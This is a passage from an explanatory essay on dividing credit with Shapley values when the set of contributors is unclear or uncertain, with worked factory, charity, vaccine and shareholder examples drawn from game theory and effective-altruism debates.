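In tests, adding these methods to two existing training algorithms, IPPO and POAM, helped teams learn more efficiently and work better with kinds of partners they hadn't met in training. The tests used two sets of simulated tasks adapted to changing teams, one with simple moving particles and the other with battles from the computer game StarCraft. In some settings, dropping one of the axioms improved the results further.

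These tests are evidence that marginal contribution is a useful guide for training when the list of agents varies. They don't cover departures in the middle of a task, because the team changes only at the start of each round. The agents also can't choose when to join, so the tests don't address the incentive to wait.

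## Who counts as a contributor, and what if their number is unknown?

In the factory with one owner and ten workers, the owner gets 5 of the 10 units and each worker gets half a unit. A worker could object that the list of agents is too short. Builders put up the factory, an inventor designed its machines, and the owner's parents supplied the money. If the factory couldn't exist without these people, they seem to belong on the list as much as the owner does.

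Suppose we add one builder and one inventor and treat both as indispensable. A worker then adds a unit only if they join after the owner, the builder and the inventor, which happens in a quarter of the joining orders.

| People on the list | Owner | Each worker | Each outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner and ten workers | 5.00 | 0.50 | – |
| Also the builder and the inventor | 2.50 | 0.25 | 2.50 |
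| Also the owner's two parents | 1.67 | 0.17 | 1.67 |

Adding people who contribute nothing changes no share, so the list can safely include a neighbor who only walks past the factory.

The objection doesn't help the workers, because their shares fall by the same factor as the owner's. If the outsiders are dead and the others divide all 10 units in proportion to their reduced shares, the owner gets 5 again and each worker gets 1/2.

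The proportions stay the same here because every dividend belongs to a coalition of the same size. In other games they can change. If nobody can produce anything without $z$ outsiders, each old dividend has $z$ more claimants, and agent $i$ gets

$$\sum_{T \ni i} \frac{d(T)}{|T| + z}$$

As $z$ grows, the differences in $|T|$ matter less, and the shares become proportional to the unweighted sum of each agent's dividends. That sum is $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$, the amount the group would lose if agent $i$ left. Counting more and more ancestors therefore leads to the simple rule of scaling each agent's last marginal contribution to fit the budget. In the first three-agent example, A, B and C get 3.83, 3.33 and 2.83 without outsiders. With two outsiders, the scaled shares are 3.93, 3.33 and 2.74, and they approach 4.17, 3.33 and 2.50 as the number of outsiders grows.

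### Three ways to draw up the list

One option is to count everyone who was causally necessary. *Shapley Values II* (Sempere, 2020) illustrates this with a puzzle by Ozzie Gooen. Emma can save 30 drowning puppies alone. She calls over Phil, who would not have noticed them otherwise, and together they save 50. If only Emma and Phil count as contributors, Emma gets credit for 40 puppies and Phil for 10. But Emma's parents were also necessary, as were their parents, and if everyone necessary is counted, each person's credit is close to zero.

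Things, as well as people, can be necessary to an outcome. In another puzzle, Emma notices 30 puppies only because a rock splashes into the pond. If the rock counts as an agent, it gets credit for 15 of them. Sempere would like a rule that doesn't have to distinguish Newton from the apple that fell on him, but suspects that no coherent rule can avoid the distinction.

In other cases, requiring contributors to be necessary is too narrow. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, so neither was necessary. Counting everyone who adds something to at least one coalition would include them both, but it can also give a share to people who did nothing. Sempere considers an organization that can produce a value of 100 by hiring one of several equally good applicants. With three applicants, the organization gets 75 and each applicant gets 8.33, including the two it doesn't hire.

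We could instead count everyone who can still withhold cooperation, or count everyone with an unsettled claim to payment. The two groups can differ.

| Possible contributor | Was necessary | Can still withhold something | Has an unsettled claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder who has received full payment | Yes | No | No |
| Inventor with a valid patent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Parents who gave the money as a gift | Yes | No | No |
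| Former owner of land that the state seized without paying | Yes | No | Yes |
| Applicant who did not get the job | No | Yes, as a substitute | No |

Listing those who can withhold cooperation makes sense for predicting how people will bargain. It seems wrong as a test of fairness, because it excludes the former landowner. Listing those with claims includes the landowner, but it depends on contracts, laws or moral views that the value function doesn't contain. It can also become circular if people use the Shapley value to find out who has a claim. A claim to a fixed amount, such as an unpaid wage, is simpler because the group can treat it as a cost and divide what remains.

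### Taking past contributions as given

Leaving the builder off the list doesn't mean removing the building. If $P$ is the set of agents whose contributions are already in place, the remaining agents play a new game:

$$v_P(S) = v(S \cup P) - v(P)$$

When $P$ contains the builder and inventor, this is the original factory game, with the same shares. The original calculation therefore accounted for the building by treating it as available to every coalition.

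The same reasoning can leave the owner with nothing. If the owner has irrevocably opened the factory to the workers, each of them can produce a unit without the owner's further cooperation, and together they get all 10. If the workers have finished and only the owner can release the goods for sale, the owner gets all 10. Dividing the value only among those who can still withhold something therefore gives people a reason to commit last, much as paying each arrival its marginal contribution does.

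One way to protect early contributors is to divide $v(P)$ among them and only the increase among the others. Sempere discusses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a rescue mission in which four people must stand on a platform to save 100 miners, and five do so. If all five step forward at once, each gets credit for 20 miners. If four are already there when the fifth arrives, the four get credit for 25 each and the fifth gets none. This method doesn't help the factory owner, because an open factory without workers has produced nothing yet.

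### Credit for charitable impact

Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their time and money, have debated which contributions to treat as given. They often measure an action by its counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happens with the action and what would have happened without it.

Sempere argues that using counterfactual impact can lead donors to make poor choices. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a project that produces 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate project that produces 10. If each expects the other to support the joint project, each calculates a counterfactual impact of 15 for joining and 10 for funding a separate project. They both join and produce 15 units in total instead of 20. If they use Shapley values, each gets credit for 7.5 units from the joint project and 10 from a separate one, so both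 prefer the separate projects.

The philosopher Toby Ord objected that this reasoning fails if Alice has already paid. Bob can then produce 15 by completing the joint project or 10 by funding his own. If he compares his Shapley share of 7.5 with 10, he will fund his own project and produce less. Ord suggested treating committed decisions as part of the environment and using the Shapley value only for decisions that are still "live".

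Sempere replies that people could exploit this by committing first. Someone could give to a favorite charity to draw in money that Bob would otherwise have spent better. Sempere concludes that the disagreement is about decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. Under a theory that considers only what a choice causes, Bob should list only people he can still affect. Other theories might also include some people who have already decided.

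Part of Ord's problem comes from a value function that leaves out what Bob could produce without Alice, which gives him a share of 7.5. Once Alice has paid, Bob can produce 10 without using her gift and 15 with it, while her gift alone produces nothing. His Shapley share in that game is 12.5, the average of 10 and 15. This is more than the 10 he would get for funding his own project, so he makes the right choice even when Alice counts as a contributor.

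The arbitrariness of the list is harder to fix. Sempere imagines that an Indian state with 10 million people spends $60 million to vaccinate 30% of them, and that a charity raises this to 35% by spending $100,000 on reminders. The government gets credit for 3.25 million vaccinations, at $18.46 each, and the charity for 250,000, at $0.40 each. If the government instead counts as ten necessary agencies, the charity's credit falls to 45,454 vaccinations and its cost per vaccination rises to $2.20, compared with about $17.40 for each agency. The charity's cost advantage shrinks from a factor of 46 to a factor of 8.

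The number of agents counted can also change how charities compare. If saving a life takes a $5,000 donation and three other necessary agents, the donor gets credit for a quarter of a life, so a full life costs $20,000. If the same work involves 100 necessary agents in total, a full life costs $500,000. An evaluator who describes one charity's partners in more detail than another's will therefore make the first charity look worse.

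Sempere considers fixing a standard list of agents, for example by treating every moment of a person's conscious experience as a separate agent. Suppose Peter tells Anna about a project in a one-hour call, and she then does 100 hours of necessary work. With two agents, they share the credit equally. If each hour is an agent, Peter gets 1/101 of the credit. This seems fairer to Anna, but it would also give her more credit for working slowly.

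### Could a community count as one agent?

In *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, David Manheim worries that effective altruists take too much credit for results that depend on others. He also argues that counterfactual reasoning can undervalue parallel efforts. Suppose three teams each have an independent 50% chance of developing a vaccine. Each team has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed. Those chances add up to 37.5%, although the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%.

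A commenter on Manheim's post replied that 12.5% is the right figure for a team that knows the other two will try. If all three want the same outcome, they can decide together how many should try. Suppose a vaccine is worth 8 and each attempt costs 2.

| Teams that try | Expected benefit | Total cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 |

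If each team assumes that the others will try, each expects to add 1 at a cost of 2, so nobody tries. If each team tries whenever its Shapley share is positive, all three try, because each gets a third of the net benefit of 1. A community that acts as one agent would have one or two teams try, for a net benefit of 2. For a single agent, the Shapley value and the counterfactual impact are the same.

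Vasco Grilo replied in the same discussion that the teams cannot choose the number of live agents, because it is a fact about the situation. He also suggested comparing each team's Shapley benefit per unit of cost, here 7/6, with other uses of its money. Manheim added that it is often impossible to coordinate with outside funders, who adjust their spending in response over the years.

Another commenter pointed out that Shapley values sum to the total value. People can maximize that total without calculating shares, while someone who maximizes their own share might do redundant work for the credit. Manheim accepted that Shapley values were the wrong tool for this and edited his post, though he still thought that advice to "model counterfactuals better" left the problem of cooperation unsolved. I think he was right to concede, because shares are needed for dividing a prize but not for deciding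 what to fund.

Counting a community as one agent also affects outsiders. Suppose the three teams need a regulator's approval, and we look only at the 87.5% chance of success. If the teams count as one agent, they share 43.75 points and the regulator gets 43.75. If they count separately, they share 34.4 points and the regulator gets 53.1, because losing one team lowers the chance of success less than losing all three. The teams' agreement to work together doesn't determine whether the regulator should count them as one agent or three.

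*Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) points out that some charities achieve little until their work reaches a tipping point, so their past results are a poor guide to the value of the next donation. Footbinding in China, for example, lasted a thousand years, then ended within a generation once a large enough minority had stopped. Côté and Steuwer think the Shapley value could solve this problem in principle, but calculating it requires knowing how many people have to change their behavior, which nobody knows in advance.

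An unknown tipping point sometimes doesn't affect how credit is divided. If 100 interchangeable families take part, each gets 1% of the credit whether the tipping point is 20 families or 80. But each family's share depends on the number of families, which may also be unknown.

### When each agent might take part

Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, extended the value function to agents who take part only with some probability. If each agent $j$ takes part independently with probability $x_j$, the expected value is

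$$f(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sum_{S \subseteq N} \Bigl[\prod_{j \in S} x_j \prod_{j \notin S} (1 - x_j)\Bigr] v(S)$$

This function is linear in each probability, and it equals $v$ when every probability is 0 or 1. Its derivative with respect to $x_i$ is agent $i$'s expected marginal contribution. If all the others take part with the same probability $t$, this is

$$g_i(t) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} t^{|S|}(1-t)^{n-1-|S|}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

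The Shapley value is the average of $g_i(t)$ over all $t$ between 0 and 1:

$$\varphi_i(v) = \int_0^1 g_i(t)\,dt$$

This follows from the random arrival times used earlier to analyze copying. When agent $i$ arrives at time $t$, each other agent is already there with probability $t$, so agent $i$ adds $g_i(t)$ on average.

In the first three-agent example, A's marginal contributions of 7 to B, 6 to C and 5 to both together give

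$$g_A(t) = 13t(1-t) + 5t^2 = 13t - 8t^2$$

The table shows what different assumptions about $t$ give each agent.

| Assumption about the others | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else takes part ($t = 0$) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each takes part with probability 1/2 | 4.50 | 4.00 | 3.50 | 12 |
| Everyone takes part ($t = 1$) | 5.00 | 4.00 | 3.00 | 12 |
| Average over all $t$ | 3.83 | 3.33 | 2.83 | 10 |

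The row for $t = 1/2$ contains the Banzhaf values, as *Multilinear Extensions and the Banzhaf Value* (Owen, 1975) showed for games in general. The row for $t = 1$ contains the counterfactual impacts. So the two sides in the charity debate use the same function but make different assumptions about who else is present.

*An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified $O(n^2)$ Computation of Shapley Vectors* (2025) gives a formula for the chance that at least one of several independent attempts succeeds. If three vaccine teams each have a 50% chance of success, each team adds $0.5(1 - 0.5t)^2$ to that chance, where $t$ is the probability that each other team tries. This is 50% if no other team tries ($t = 0$) and 12.5% if both others do ($t = 1$). The average over all $t$ from 0 to 1 is 29.2%, a third of the 87.5% chance that at least one of the three teams succeeds.

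Someone who expects high turnout could give more weight to large values of $t$. Other distributions of $t$ give other semivalues (Liu, Parilina and Zhao, 2026, *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*), but the payments may then no longer add up to the budget. From each unit of a coalition's dividend, its $s$ members together receive $s$ times the average of $t^{s-1}$. This total equals 1 for every $s$ only if $t$ is uniformly distributed, because only then is the average of $t^{s-1}$ always $1/s$. The Shapley value therefore uses a uniform $t$ to divide what everyone produces together, not to forecast turnout.

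### Two agents or ten?

Suppose identical agents share a prize of 1 equally, and there are either 2 or 10 of them with equal probability. An agent who will certainly take part has an expected share of

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{1}{10} = 0.3$$

The average number of agents is 6, but the average share is more than 1/6, or about 0.17, because the large share in the small group raises the average by more than the small share in the large group lowers it. For any uncertain number of agents $n$, the average of $1/n$ is at least 1 divided by the average $n$.

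The answer changes if taking part is evidence about the number of agents. Suppose the organizer chooses the agents at random from a pool of ten people. Each person in the pool is certain to take part if there are ten places but has only a one in five chance if there are two. Someone who is chosen should therefore consider ten agents five times as likely as two. That person's expected share is $\frac{5}{6} \cdot \frac{1}{10} + \frac{1}{6} \cdot \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{6}$, so here dividing by the average number gives the right answer. The expected share of 0.3 applies to someone like the project's founder, who takes part in either case.

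Neither number works as a fixed payment. If the organizer pays each agent 0.3, two agents receive only 0.6 in total and ten receive 3, so the organizer has to count the agents before paying them.

In some games, expected shares depend only on the average number of agents. Suppose each agent has a mass of 1 and the group produces the square of its total mass. Each agent then gets 2 in a group of two and 10 in a group of ten. If the two sizes are equally likely, the expected share is 6, the same as in a group of six. In the factory, each worker gets 1/2 regardless of how many there are, and the owner gets 1/2 per worker.

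If the agents aren't identical, the organizer can list everyone who might take part and assign each coalition the expected value of what its members who show up can produce. Absent agents add nothing, so by additivity and the null-agent condition, each agent's Shapley value in this new game equals its expected share in the original one. Suppose A and B can each earn 100 alone but only 100 together, A always comes, and B comes half the time. A gets 100 when B is absent and 50 when B is present, for an average of 75, and B averages 25. The new game gives the same result, since A is worth 100 alone, B is worth 50 alone, and together they are worth 100.

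*Solving Cooperative Reliability Games* (Bachrach, Meir and colleagues, 2012) shows that unreliable agents can make an agreement more stable in games of this kind. Suppose any two of three agents can earn 100. No division is in the core, because some pair can always do better by leaving the third agent out. If each agent independently shows up half the time, a pair can expect 25 and all three together can expect 50. An equal division gives each pair 33.3, so no pair gains by leaving. Some division is in the core of this game as long as each agent's probability of showing up is at most 3/4.

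Most work on uncertainty in cooperative games does not focus on an unknown number of agents. *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (Grabisch and Lorenzini, 2026) traces a line of models from Abraham Charnes and Daniel Granot's work in the 1970s that make each coalition's value random but keep the set of agents fixed. In Charnes and Granot's approach, the group promises payments before it knows the result and adjusts them afterward, in one version by changing them all by the same factor. Listing every agent who might take part turns uncertainty about the set of agents into a problem of this type, but this requires knowing who might take part and how likely each combination of agents is.

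### Infinitely many agents

If there are many small agents, the organizer may not need their exact number. *Values of games with infinitely many players* (Neyman, 2002) describes models in which a few large agents face an "ocean" of individually insignificant ones. Suppose one shareholder has a third of the votes, an ocean of small shareholders has the rest, and a majority controls the company. If the large shareholder arrives at time $t$, about a fraction $t$ of the ocean is already there, with $2t/3$ of the votes. The large shareholder completes a majority if the ocean's share of the votes so far is at least 1/6 but less than 1/2, which happens when $t$ is between 1/4 and 3/4. It therefore gets half of the value. This result is a good approximation whether there are 10,000 small shareholders or 20,000, as long as each has very few votes.

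*Values of games with a continuum of players* (Kannai, 1966) defined values for such games as limits of values in finite games. For smooth value functions, averaging an agent's marginal contribution over $t$, the fraction of everyone already present, leads to Aumann–Shapley division. The calculation is harder when the value function has a kink or a jump. In a market with equal amounts of left and right gloves, an extra left glove adds 1 when left gloves are scarcer than right gloves and nothing when they are more plentiful. A random fraction $t$ of everyone contains equal amounts of both, which is where the value function has its kink. *The Shapley value in the non differentiable case* solves this by averaging over small random deviations from the equal mix. Each type of glove is then scarce half the time, so each side of the market gets half of the value.

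A budget is harder to divide among an endless list of separate agents than among an ocean. If infinitely many identical agents must share 100 equally, any positive share would add up to more than 100, and a share of zero would leave the whole budget unpaid. In an ocean, individuals also get zero, but groups can get a positive amount. For example, half of the small shareholders in the company get half of the ocean's share, which is a quarter of the total value.
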